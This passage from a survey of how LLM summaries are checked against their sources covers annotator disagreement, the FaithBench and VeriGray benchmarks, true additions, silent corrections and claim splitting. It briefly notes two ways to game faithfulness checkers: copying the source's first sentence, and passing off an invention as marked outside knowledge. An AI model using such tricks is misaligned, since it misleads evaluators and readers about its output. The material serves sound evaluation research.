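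They then held back ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which should fit well if raters scatter around one right answer. The second could combine several bell curves, which should fit better if raters fall into separate camps. The models predicted the held-back ratings equally well for most pairs, but where they differed, the one with several curves nearly always did better. The disagreements persisted when more ratings were collected or the amount of context changed, so for some pairs a majority vote only shows which camp was larger.

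Annotators disagree most about cases that fall between clearly supported and clearly unsupported. For *X-PARADE* (2023), annotators compared paragraphs in different languages and marked content as the same, new or inferable. They agreed strongly about what was the same and what was new, but less about what was inferable. Some saw how to infer the content from the other paragraph, while others missed the inference and marked the content as new.

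Annotators probably disagree partly because they know different things. Attributable to Identified Sources, a widely used annotation framework by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues (2023), relies on an idealized "generic hearer". In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and that guidelines often don't specify how much outside knowledge annotators may use.

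The main example is an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and in 1986 he received his sixth. A model's summary included the claim that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans would consider this claim fully supported because they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but someone who doesn't follow golf would find nothing in those lines about winning a tournament. A standard based on a "generic" reader doesn't specify whether that reader follows golf.

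### FaithBench

One response is to give the doubtful cases their own labels. Vectara, which runs the leaderboard described earlier, built a dataset called FaithBench with researchers from several universities. The published version, by Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), contains 750 summaries, ten models' summaries of each of 75 passages. The team deliberately chose passages on which five popular detectors often disagreed. Eleven people then marked any stretch of a summary that went beyond the passage, using three labels:

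- *Unwanted* means that the passage contradicts the text, or that the text is neither inferable from the passage nor factual.
- *Benign* means that the text is clearly a hallucination (here, something the passage doesn't support), but that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- *Questionable* means that "classification may differ depending on whom you ask".

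The 2024 version gives examples of changes a summary might make to a passage. Adding the first name when changing "President Biden" to "Joe Biden" is benign. Changing a train's delay from 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours" is questionable. Concluding that no birds can fly because penguins can't is an unwanted error.

How a team treats these labels can change which model looks best. The table shows the percentage of each model's 75 summaries that would fail under each of three rules. Each summary gets the worst label it contains.

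| Model | Unwanted fails | Questionable also fails | Benign also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties with Llama 3.1 70B if only unwanted text counts, but is almost 15 points worse if everything counts. Much of what it added was apparently true or reasonable. The rates are high because the passages were hard, so they aren't estimates of how often these models go wrong on ordinary text.

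The annotators found the two middle labels, benign and questionable, difficult. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which readers can interpret like kappa. Alpha was 0.749 for separating consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.679 when benign was added as a third class, and to 0.582 when benign was merged into consistent and questionable was the third class instead. These figures came after a second round, in which the annotators discussed their disagreements. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0, although most of the annotators were experts in the subject.

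The problem of uneven knowledge had already appeared in a pilot, where many samples used European sports terms that the annotators didn't know. The team inspected the passages and removed the affected samples. This was a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it also removed some of the cases in which readers' knowledge matters most.

Some of the published examples are hard to reconcile. One passage named the director and screenwriters of *Finding Dory* without calling it a film, and a summary that called it a film received the benign label. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries as of February 22, 2020. A summary that called them cases of "the disease" received the unwanted label because the annotator thought the passage left this uncertain, though most readers in 2020 would have known what the cases were.

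Detectors did badly on FaithBench. Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries that a detector passes and the share of bad ones that it flags. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector, RAGAS, which used GPT-4o to check individual statements, reached 62.31%. GPT-4o with a simple prompt reached 56.18%, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1 reached 55.27%. Disagreements among a group of detectors that included GPT-4o and an open version of HHEM determined which passages were in the benchmark, so low scores were expected from those two.

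However, uncertainty about inference doesn't explain most of the errors, so a better rule about inference wouldn't have fixed them. The scoring treated benign text as acceptable, so a strict detector would lose points for flagging "Joe Biden". But for nine of the 13 detectors whose errors the researchers broke down, more than 70% of the mistakes came from passing unwanted text as consistent.

### VeriGray

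Ding and colleagues tried to replace "benign" and "questionable" with labels that depend less on taste. Their dataset, VeriGray, gives each summary sentence one label. The table defines the labels and gives the share of sentences in each class. In the definitions, *s* is a summary sentence, *D* is the source document, and *E* is external world knowledge, excluding knowledge of language such as vocabulary and grammar. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ¬*s* means that *s* is false, and *E* ∪ *D* is the world knowledge and the document combined.

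| Class | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for each event, relation and state in s | 63% |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but D lacks an equivalent for some part of s | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | 8% |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s, and E ∪ D ⊭ s | 11% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | About 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings put s in different classes | Under 1% |

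The small remainder consists of sentences without factual content, such as an offer to explain more.

The golf sentence is Out-Dependent because the six Masters wins follow only from combining the six jackets in *D* with the fact in *E* that Masters winners receive them. An implicitly supported sentence needs no fact from *E*. For example, one article reported that Eugene, Oregon, had won the right to host the 2021 athletics championships and that Osaka was "also awarded" the 2007 event without a bidding process. A summary added that Eugene's was not the first such award, which follows from the article but isn't stated in it.

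An ambiguous sentence can be supported on one reading but not on another. One summary described a chemical plant as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where "in 2007" could date either the protests or the move. The source gives that date only for the protests.

The documents came from FaithBench. Ding and colleagues removed those that contradicted themselves and those that were very short compared with their summaries, and they discarded the old labels. They then added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the small model Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students in language technology labeled the sentences, and a second annotator reviewed each instance. For an Out-Dependent label, the annotator had to find the missing fact with Bing and cite a reliable page. Five language models also judged the sentences outside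 the two doubtful classes, and the annotators rechecked the label wherever any model's judgment differed from it.

About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the source, and another 15% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Its failure rate could therefore be 6% or 21%, depending on whether the second group counts as failures, which many benchmarks leave to their annotators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of fabricated and contradicting sentences, at 3%, and Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 29%.

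Ding and colleagues then tested detectors only on the clear cases, leaving out sentences that were Out-Dependent, ambiguous or without facts. The next table shows some of the results. "Caught" is the share of fabricated and contradicting sentences that the detector flagged, and "correct flags" is the share of its flags that were right. Lynx and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of checking.

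| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Caught | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 81.4% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% | 23.0% | 86.8% |
| Lynx 70B | 67.2% | 40.8% | 54.4% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 61.8% | 27.9% | 55.2% |

Even the best detector missed three in ten of the bad sentences, and a third of its flags were wrong. These results are from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

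A second measure, the ranking loss, used all 2,044 sentences. It orders the classes from contradicting up to explicitly supported and, across all pairs of sentences from different classes, counts how often the detector ranks the less faithful sentence higher. A tie counts as half an error. GPT-5 with web pages had a loss of 32.6%, against 50% for random guessing. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the measure reduces each detector's output to two grades while the labels have seven, which forces ties. Given the class shares above, a detector that sorted every sentence correctly into those two grades would still have a loss of about 18%.

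The models mostly mislabeled Out-Dependent sentences as supported. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models were using facts from memory without identifying them as outside knowledge. For example, a judge with the green jacket in its training data may treat a text that mentions the jacket as if it also mentioned the Masters. If so, telling a judge to ignore outside knowledge may not be enough.

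The best practical result came when GPT-5, with web pages, accepted only the sentences it classed as explicitly supported. It accepted over 60% of all the sentences, with an error rate under 4%. About 14% of all the sentences were fabricated or contradicted the source. In a batch of 1,000 sentences, such a checker might accept 600, including up to 24 of the roughly 140 bad ones. The other 400 would need another check, perhaps by a person. GPT-5 had an advantage that an ordinary checker wouldn't have, because the web pages came from the annotators' own saved collection, which already contained the facts behind the Out-Dependent labels.

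### Where language ends and the world begins

Ding and colleagues criticize the FaithBench labels as subjective and hard to apply consistently, and they list several that they consider wrong. One passage mentioned the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary called it the 2014 prize. All the FaithBench annotators marked this as consistent, although a reader would have to know when the prize began to work out the year. In another passage, the golfer Camilo Villegas made two of the five holes-in-one hit that day, and the total of five equaled a record. The summary credited him with the record for his two. Three of the four annotators marked this as benign or questionable, but it is wrong.

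One of Ding and colleagues' corrections looks doubtful. According to a passage about a Russian jet, Turkey insisted that the jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". A summary changed this to Syrian airspace. The FaithBench annotators unanimously labeled the change unwanted, but Ding and colleagues relabeled it ambiguous because "its" has more than one reading. However, "its" most naturally refers to Turkey, and the only other candidate in that sentence is the jet, so neither reading supports "Syrian airspace".

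VeriGray's definitions also depend on separating knowledge of language from knowledge of the world. Inferring "a river overflows its banks" from "a river floods", an example from *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018), seems to require only the meaning of "floods". The distinction is less clear for the green jacket, which Ding and colleagues count as world knowledge. Golf writers use "green jacket" to mean a Masters win, so for their readers it is vocabulary. Similarly, an ordinary dictionary may define warfarin as an anticoagulant, which would move that claim from specialist knowledge to word meaning. Even the analysis of the river example uses dictionary definitions as a source of both lexical and world knowledge.

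So the distinction isn't sound in principle. It works better in practice because the annotators had to cite a page for each Out-Dependent label, and another person can check whether the cited fact is needed. An annotator who knows golf well might still not notice that a needed fact is missing.

The formal definitions have three other gaps, the first of which concerns implicature. Ding and colleagues let every reader use pragmatic knowledge, which covers what speakers suggest without stating, as part of their knowledge of language. But they define support as logical implication, and "some of the patients recovered" suggests that others didn't without logically implying it. An annotator could therefore defend marking the claim that some patients didn't recover as either supported or unsupported.

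The definition of Out-Dependent also covers claims that don't rely on the source, because if *E* alone entails a sentence, then *E* and *D* together entail it too. For example, "Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen" would be Out-Dependent in a summary of an article about golf. The definition therefore groups true additions like this one with inferences that combine the source with one more fact. Other true statements are classed as "fabricated" because the annotators couldn't confirm them with a search.

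Finally, the definitions assume that *D* and *E* never conflict. If the source gives a wrong date and world knowledge gives the right one, they contradict each other, and in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement. Every fabricated sentence about that source would then count as Out-Dependent. The scheme therefore needs a separate rule for sources with errors.

### A rule that two people can apply

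The following rule uses VeriGray's separate label for outside knowledge and is meant to close some of the gaps. It should come with worked examples from the documents the team will check.

1. Name the intended reader, and name the reference works that define that reader's vocabulary. For a general audience, this could be one ordinary dictionary, without its entries for people and places.
2. Pass paraphrases, arithmetic on figures in the source, and combinations of statements that clearly concern the same thing. Also pass steps that need only a definition from the named works.
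3. Allow a claim to be weaker or less certain than the source, but never stronger.
4. If the claim follows from a passage in the source plus an established outside fact, label it "needs outside knowledge". The checker must quote the passage and write out the missing fact.
5. Mark likely guesses as unsupported. Do the same for claims that don't depend on any passage in the source, even if they are true.
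6. If a sentence has two natural readings with different verdicts, report both.

The third point, that a claim may be vaguer than its source but not stronger, comes from the prompt that Ding and colleagues gave their detectors, and it resolves many small disputes. "Almost 3 hours" is vaguer than 2 hours 45 minutes, so it passes. "No birds can fly" is stronger than a statement about penguins, so it fails. The word "clearly" in the sentence about Waters's taxes fails for the same reason.

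The fourth point replaces an argument about what people know with a short note that a reader can assess. The note would be "Assumes that Masters winners receive a green jacket" for the golf summary and "Assumes that Lyon is in France" for the Lyon summary. Some readers would find the Lyon note annoying. A team can avoid such notes by writing a short list of facts to allow, perhaps the countries of large cities and the first names of heads of state. The list will be somewhat arbitrary, but two people will apply it in the same way. A separate check, which may involve looking up the missing fact, determines whether it is true.

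The number of notes should be manageable. At VeriGray's rate of 8%, a 20-sentence summary would have one or two. Teams that need a single failure rate can publish it both with and without the labeled claims, because the two figures can differ widely, as they did for GPT-5.

For different readers, the team mainly changes the reference works in the first point. For a golf magazine, the team could add a glossary that defines the green jacket, so the claim about Nicklaus would pass without a note. For a summary aimed at cardiologists, it could add a medical dictionary, so "warfarin" and "anticoagulant" would need no explanation. A leaflet for patients should keep the notes, because patients are less able to supply the missing fact or notice that it is wrong.

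However, a guess doesn't count as supported just because the readers are experts. A cardiologist may be nearly certain that the Lyon trial assigned its patients at random, but the source doesn't contain that information, and someone may later cite the summary as evidence that it does. Medical notes need particular care, because even an inference any doctor would draw can put a diagnosis in the patient's record that nobody has made.

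## Judging true additions and corrected errors in summaries

The choice of criterion causes the most trouble in summaries, because a summary leaves out most of its source, restates the rest in more general terms, and sometimes explains a word that readers may not know. Each step takes the summary further from what the source literally contains.

Suppose that Anne Moreau, an invented doctor on the Lyon trial, writes this letter to a newspaper:

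"Of the 120 over-70s who took warfarin in our trial, 11 had a serious bleed, compared with three on the placebo. I would not give this drug to my own father without a long talk first."

Three models summarize it:

- Of the 120 over-70s who took warfarin in the trial, 11 had a serious bleed.
- A doctor urges caution in giving older people warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.
- Anne Moreau warns that warfarin can cause serious bleeding and interacts badly with many common medicines.

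The first summary copies a sentence and would pass any source check, but nobody could tell from it what Moreau thinks. The second is the most useful, yet a strict check flags it because the letter doesn't explain what warfarin does. The third's warning that warfarin interacts with many medicines is true, so a lenient check might pass it. But Moreau never mentioned interactions, and a reader who attributed the warning to her would be misquoting her.

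Strictly, the third summary should fail a truth check too, because it makes a false claim about Moreau. It passes only if the checker drops "Anne Moreau warns that" and tests the rest. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist question for judges about whether a summary attributes statements to people who didn't make them in the source. Even when a summary of a letter names no speaker, readers assume that its contents come from the letter. This implied attribution is the best reason to use a source check for summaries, and it applies to true additions as well as false ones.

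### The reward for copying

A source check used alone favors the first kind of summary. Maynez and colleagues point out that a system could game such a check by returning the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. For each article, they also used an entailment classifier to pick the best-supported summary from four models. This raised the share of summaries with no unsupported content to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single model, but lowered a score for word overlap with the journalists' own summaries from 31.3 to 28.9. They recommend using the two kinds of measure together.

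*Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reports that how much a system copies is strongly related to how faithful its summaries are. It proposes comparing each system with a control that copies just as much. Several methods that had seemed to improve faithfulness did not consistently beat such a control, so at least part of their advantage came from copying more.

Some newer methods directly encourage copying from the source. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises the probability, as the model writes, of words that appear in the source. This improved an automated consistency score on news summaries, but a model can use the source's words without following what the source says. On questions where the supplied text contradicted the model's memory, the simplest version reached 36% accuracy with Mistral-7B, compared with 74% for the best competing method.

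### News summaries in 2020 and 2021

Maynez and colleagues ran the first large human study of the problem. They collected five one-sentence summaries for each of 500 BBC articles, four by models of the time and one by the article's journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries alongside its article and marked any words that the article didn't support.

Depending on the model, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked. The same was true of 77% of the journalists' summaries, mostly because of how the dataset was built. It uses the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source, and journalists often don't repeat a full name or date from the opening sentence. Models trained on these pairs learned to add such details whether or not they had the information to get them right.

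In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the models' 1,869 unsupported summaries were true. The best model, BERTS2S, produced unsupported but true summaries for 7.8% of the articles, and the worst did so for 2.6%. True summaries therefore made up about 11% of BERTS2S's unsupported ones and 3% of the worst model's. Maynez and colleagues still argued for accepting true additions that improve a summary. They gave the example of a sports report, which is more engaging when its writer understands the game.

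In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) made a stronger case for additions. In their main example, an article on the migrant crisis refers only to "Mr Juncker", while the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title and first name are correct, and many readers would need them.

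The researchers took 800 summaries of BBC articles by BART, a newer model, and extracted 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers. They labeled each one, searching online when the article didn't settle it:

| Label | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

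Just over half of the 862 additions were true, far more than the 11% in the earlier study. BART was a better model, but the two studies also measured truth differently. Maynez and colleagues judged whole sentences, so one wrong detail made a summary false, and all three annotators had to agree that a summary was true. Cao and colleagues judged each detail separately and looked only at names, places, dates and numbers. A summary that invented an event but named the right people would do much better under Cao and colleagues' method.

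They also built a detector to tell true additions from false ones. For a detail *e*, with *c* the rest of the summary and *S* the article, it compares two probabilities from language models:

- the prior, P(*e* | *c*), is the probability of the detail without the article;
- the posterior, P(*e* | *c*, *S*), is its probability with the article.

An article that mentions Mr Juncker and the European Parliament makes "Jean-Claude" much more likely, but an article about an unnamed café does little to raise the probability of "Waverley", a name that BART invented. A simple classifier that used a detail's probability with and without the article, along with whether the detail appeared in the article, was 91% accurate at judging truth. Checking only whether the detail appeared in the article was 81% accurate. For judging whether the article supported the detail, however, that check was about 93%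 accurate, almost as good as the classifier.

Only 61% of the details that the detector labeled as true additions really were, so it was not accurate enough to approve additions by itself. It was more useful in training. When the researchers penalized a summarizer for details that the detector labeled false, the share of details labeled true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and true additions did not become rarer. The same detector produced those figures, so they probably overstate the improvement. Still, they suggest that a model can learn to add fewer false details without simply copying more of the source.

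### What current models add

Current models add much less. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of unsupported content (hallucination) between 6% and 21% for twelve models. The drop from over 70% isn't all due to better models, because these figures come from different articles and a different judge, and these models weren't trained to imitate BBC opening sentences.

The best evidence on everyday use comes from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 41,331 summaries of American news articles from the assistants built into Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and used a language model to compare each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither supported nor contradicted 14.7%. That last share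 was 9.9% for Edge and 20.1% for Chrome.

The study calls the 82.8% "accuracy", but the figure comes from checking the summaries against their sources. The researchers also read 90 of the summaries closely and found little outright fabrication. Most of the problems were loose wording or supplementary information. As with Vectara's leaderboard, the percentages don't show whether Chrome's summaries contain more helpful context or more errors than Edge's.

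*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is less favorable to the models. It compares human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. When four automated tools checked the claims against outside evidence, the human summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. When the tools used only the source, the human summaries fell below the models' average on one dataset, SciNews, whose instructions invite writers to explain technical terms. Their scores recovered when the tools used outside evidence. The paper concludes that people more often add material to give context, while models more often make it up. The SciNews result shows that a source check can rank the better writer lower. But differences in average scores are only indirect evidence about why models add material, and the browser study found little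 invention.

Many researchers still count true additions as errors. *LEMON* (2026), a study of tools for monitoring models, says its judge was right to flag an accurate explanation of DNA replication that wasn't in the passage. For *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026), students rated computer-generated podcasts and had to mark down unsupported additions, even plausible ones. That rule seems harsh for podcasts, which people often choose to have a difficult document explained.

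*Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) has a better solution. It uses RAGTruth, a dataset whose annotators marked unsupported passages and separately noted which were true. The study counts these true but unsupported passages as errors in its main results, then repeats the analysis without them.

### When a model corrects its source

Sources also contain mistakes, which a model may be able to correct. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correct their sources. In its opening example, a student's essay calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. When the teacher asks for a summary of the essay, the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period.

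The researchers used two methods to plant errors in 1,000 Wikipedia texts, replacing names, places and similar details. The first, called "noise" in the table, starts from the list of numbers that the language model BERT uses to represent a word.

The first method adds a small random change to the numbers that represent a word, then picks the word whose numbers are closest to the result. This might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". The second method, swapping, uses GPT-4o to generate a replacement of the same type and similar length that isn't a synonym, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein".

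Eight models then summarized the texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. The prompt for summaries was just "Summarize the given text." For summaries and rephrasings, a program searched the output for the planted detail and the original one, which gave four possible outcomes:

- only the planted detail appears, so the model followed the source;
- only the original appears, which the study calls "harmful factuality";
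- both appear;
- neither appears.

The table shows how often only the original appeared, as a percentage of all planted errors.

| Model | Summary, noise | Summary, swap | Rephrasing, noise | Rephrasing, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| o1 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| o4-mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
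| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

These rates look low mainly because summaries leave out most details. GPT-4o's summaries omitted 83% of the details altered by noise. Among the details that appeared in either original or altered form, 32% appeared only in the original form, compared with 10% for swaps. The noise method always inserts a single word, even when replacing a longer name, so its errors may have been easier to spot.

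Omission also explains much of why summaries restored fewer altered details from late in a text. With noise, GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the altered details from the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% of those from the last quarter. Among altered details that the summaries mentioned, it restored 41% and 21%, respectively. The rate was highest for details central to the text's theme, which a summary is most likely to include. GPT-4o restored 20.5% of these, counting those that the summaries left out.

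Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more errors. This is true of GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o-mini and, with some noise, of the three Llama models. But o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest correction rates for summaries, while o1 had the lowest for rephrasing. Knowing more facts probably makes corrections possible, but training must also affect whether a model makes them.

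Corrections were much more common in question answering. In one test, the model saw the altered text and chose between the planted detail and the original. GPT-4.1 chose the planted detail in 64% of questions about swaps but only 40% of questions about noise. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, chose it in 79% and 70%, respectively.

Some of these corrections may not have required outside knowledge. The researchers describe one comparison as altering only the first appearance of each detail. If so, the true name could still appear later in the text. When they excluded details that appeared more than once, GPT-4o's correction rate for swaps in the first quarter of the text fell from 4.4% to 1.7%. Summaries are also less likely to mention details that appear only once, but among the details they did mention, the rate still fell from 11% to 7%.

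To explain the behavior, Li and colleagues examined outputs that contained both the planted detail and the original, and identified three mechanisms:

- *Error correction*: the model contrasts the two, as in "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest mountain".
- *Coreference and homonym mixing*: the model treats two names for one thing as separate things, or confuses two things that share a name.
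- *Conflation*: the model combines separate people or events, for example by putting two actors in the same film when the source had only one of them in it.

GPT-4.1 scored a sample of these outputs from 0 to 5 for each mechanism. For summaries with noise, it gave its own outputs 2.1 for error correction and GPT-4o's 1.0. However, an output that names both mountains corrects the source openly, so these cases are weak evidence about why models make silent corrections.

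When the researchers added a short instruction to use only the given text and not "interior knowledge", the rate of silent correction in summaries with noise fell by about half for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 5.9% to under 2.5%. Such an instruction is worth including, but a checker still has to look for silent corrections.

### When readers want the correction

The label "harmful" fits the corrected summary of the student's essay. The teacher needs to know what the student wrote, and the summary hides the error, which is the most important thing about the essay. The same is true of corrected summaries of witness statements, historical documents and anything the reader intends to quote or grade.

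It fits less well when the reader wants to learn about the subject. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page about Confucius presumably wants the summary to name the right country. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists said a summary shouldn't repeat errors from its source. You can't tell from the prompt "Summarize the given text" which kind of reader is asking, so the study's rates include corrections that many people would welcome.

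Even those people would usually want to know about the correction. If an article gives the wrong dose of a drug, its other figures should be checked too, and readers won't know to do that if the summary corrects the dose without saying so. The model may also be wrong. Every correction in Li and colleagues' study restored what Wikipedia had said, but outside an experiment the source may be right and the model's information out of date. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a source about the Paris 2024 Olympics and a model that favors "Tokyo".

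Models also make the opposite mistake. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave models altered medical evidence. The models mostly accepted it, even when it was dangerous or implausible, and answered without caveats.

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 false statements, such as the claim that Tesla launched the Model S in 2008. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of them when they appeared in a plain question. The researchers then put each statement into requests for a piece of writing, with details such as a length limit and an instruction to add no commentary. For 90% of the statements GPT-5.1 had corrected, at least one of up to ten such requests led it to write as if the statement were true. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 31%. Counting the worst of up to ten attempts makes these rates high, and the errors came from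 the user's request, not from a document. But requests for summaries often ask for brevity and no commentary, and both instructions made open corrections less likely.

Chen and colleagues count a silent correction as a weak form of success, while Li and colleagues count it as the failure they set out to measure. Training a model to do well on the first test could therefore make it do worse on the second.

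### What the summary can do instead

A human or AI writer can handle a wrong source or a useful outside fact in several ways. The table uses the Lyon article, which says the trial ran at two hospitals. Suppose the trial registry correctly lists three. The source check in the table is strict.

| Choice | Example | Source check | Truth check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the detail | The trial enrolled 240 patients. | Pass | Pass |
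| Repeat the error | The trial ran at two hospitals. | Pass | Fail |
| Attribute the error | According to the article, the trial ran at two hospitals. | Pass | Pass, as a claim about the article |
| Correct it silently | The trial ran at three hospitals. | Fail | Pass |
| Correct it openly | The article gives two hospitals, but the trial registry lists three. | Fails on the registry | Pass |
| Add a fact silently | The trial took place in France. | Fail | Pass |
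| Attribute the added fact | According to the article, the trial took place in France. | Fail | Fail, as a claim about the article |
| Add a fact openly | The trial took place in Lyon (which is in France, though the article doesn't say so). | Fails on France | Pass |

Leaving out a doubtful claim is the only choice that passes both checks regardless of how the checker treats attribution. A system tuned to pass both will therefore leave out anything doubtful, including details that readers need. Testing whether the summary is adequate, as FACTS Grounding does with responses, can counter this.

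Attribution works well for errors the writer hasn't noticed, since "according to the article" is accurate whether or not the article is right. One such phrase at the start can cover a short summary. But attribution doesn't warn readers about a known error, and many will believe it anyway. For added facts, attribution makes things worse, because it turns a true statement about the world into a false one about the article.

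A summary that openly corrects a source's error gives readers the most information, but a strict source check penalizes it. The check needs an exception for facts that the summary clearly marks as coming from elsewhere, and a truth check should then examine those facts. Without the truth check, a model could get any invention past the checker by labeling it as outside knowledge. The source check still applies to the marked sentence, since it can confirm that the article gives two hospitals and doesn't mention France.

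Editors have long put their own explanations inside a quotation in square brackets and written "sic" after an error they keep deliberately. A summary of the student's essay could keep the claim that Confucius was American and note the mistake. A summary for someone studying philosophy could give the correct country and mention the essay's error. For Moreau's letter, brackets are enough: "Anne Moreau, a doctor, urges caution in giving older people warfarin [a drug that prevents blood clots]."

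## Running a source check claim by claim

A source check on more than a sentence or two usually has five steps. The checker splits the text into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, finds the relevant passages in the source, gives each claim a verdict, and combines the verdicts. The rule on inference is meant to apply when the checker gives each verdict, but choices in the other steps can tighten or loosen it without anyone noticing.

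An invented example can go through all five. The source is the longer text about the trial in Lyon, with one more sentence at the end:

"The trial enrolled 240 patients at two hospitals in Lyon, and 60 of them dropped out. Every patient was over 70. Half of the patients took warfarin and the other half took a placebo. According to the company that paid for the trial, the patients tolerated warfarin well."

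A model summarizes it:

"A randomized French trial tested an anticoagulant in 240 people over 70. Doctors followed them for a year. A quarter dropped out. The company that paid for the trial said the patients tolerated the drug well."

### Splitting the text

The first sentence of the summary makes five claims, about randomization, France, the type of drug, the number of people and their age. The other sentences make one each, so there are eight in all. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that splitting has no natural end. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York contains one claim about each state, but also implies that California exists. It makes sense to stop when the parts could no longer get different verdicts.

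Metropolitansky and Larson compared four splitting methods on answers by Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to run all of them. Claimify is their own method.

| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

About one in nine of the claims DnD produced included information that wasn't in the original answer. VeriScore rarely added information, but it dropped more than two-fifths of the details, so those details would never be checked.

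Simple encyclopedic prose is easier to split into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports one error and three omissions from a reading of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. News is harder because its sentences are dense. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) counted how many names, dates and numbers remained after splitting. The small model Qwen3-8B kept over 99% of them in sentences from Wikipedia but only 83% in news items, though the count treats some harmless rewording as a loss. Asking the model to repair its own list raised the news figure to 88%, but such repairs sometimes merge claims that the model had correctly separated.

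Splitters also add claims that the text doesn't make. In *FIZZ* (2024), a sentence about the size of a floating mass yielded the claim "The mass is a noun". FIZZ removes such claims by using an entailment model to compare each claim with the summary it came from. Any source check could do the same, so that the summary isn't marked down for claims the splitter added.

Researchers wrote many splitting prompts for truth checks, and these can cause errors in a source check. *SciClaims* (2025), a system for checking biomedical claims, instructs its model to ignore statements about the passage itself, such as "The study explains how the Earth orbits the Sun." That makes sense if the next step is to search the medical literature. But a splitter that does the same in a source check might reduce the third sentence of the Lyon summary to "The patients tolerated the drug well." The source only reports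 this as the company's opinion, so a strict check would flag the sentence even though the summary was correct.

The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instead treats "X says Y" as a fact about what X said, even if Y is speculative. That is right for a source check, but a truth check must also check whether Y is true, because the company may well have said that patients tolerated the drug when they didn't.

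Other material can disappear at this step too:

- SciClaims leaves out common knowledge, such as the fact that the Earth is a planet. With such a splitter, the claim that the trial took place in France might never reach the judge, however strict the judge's prompt.
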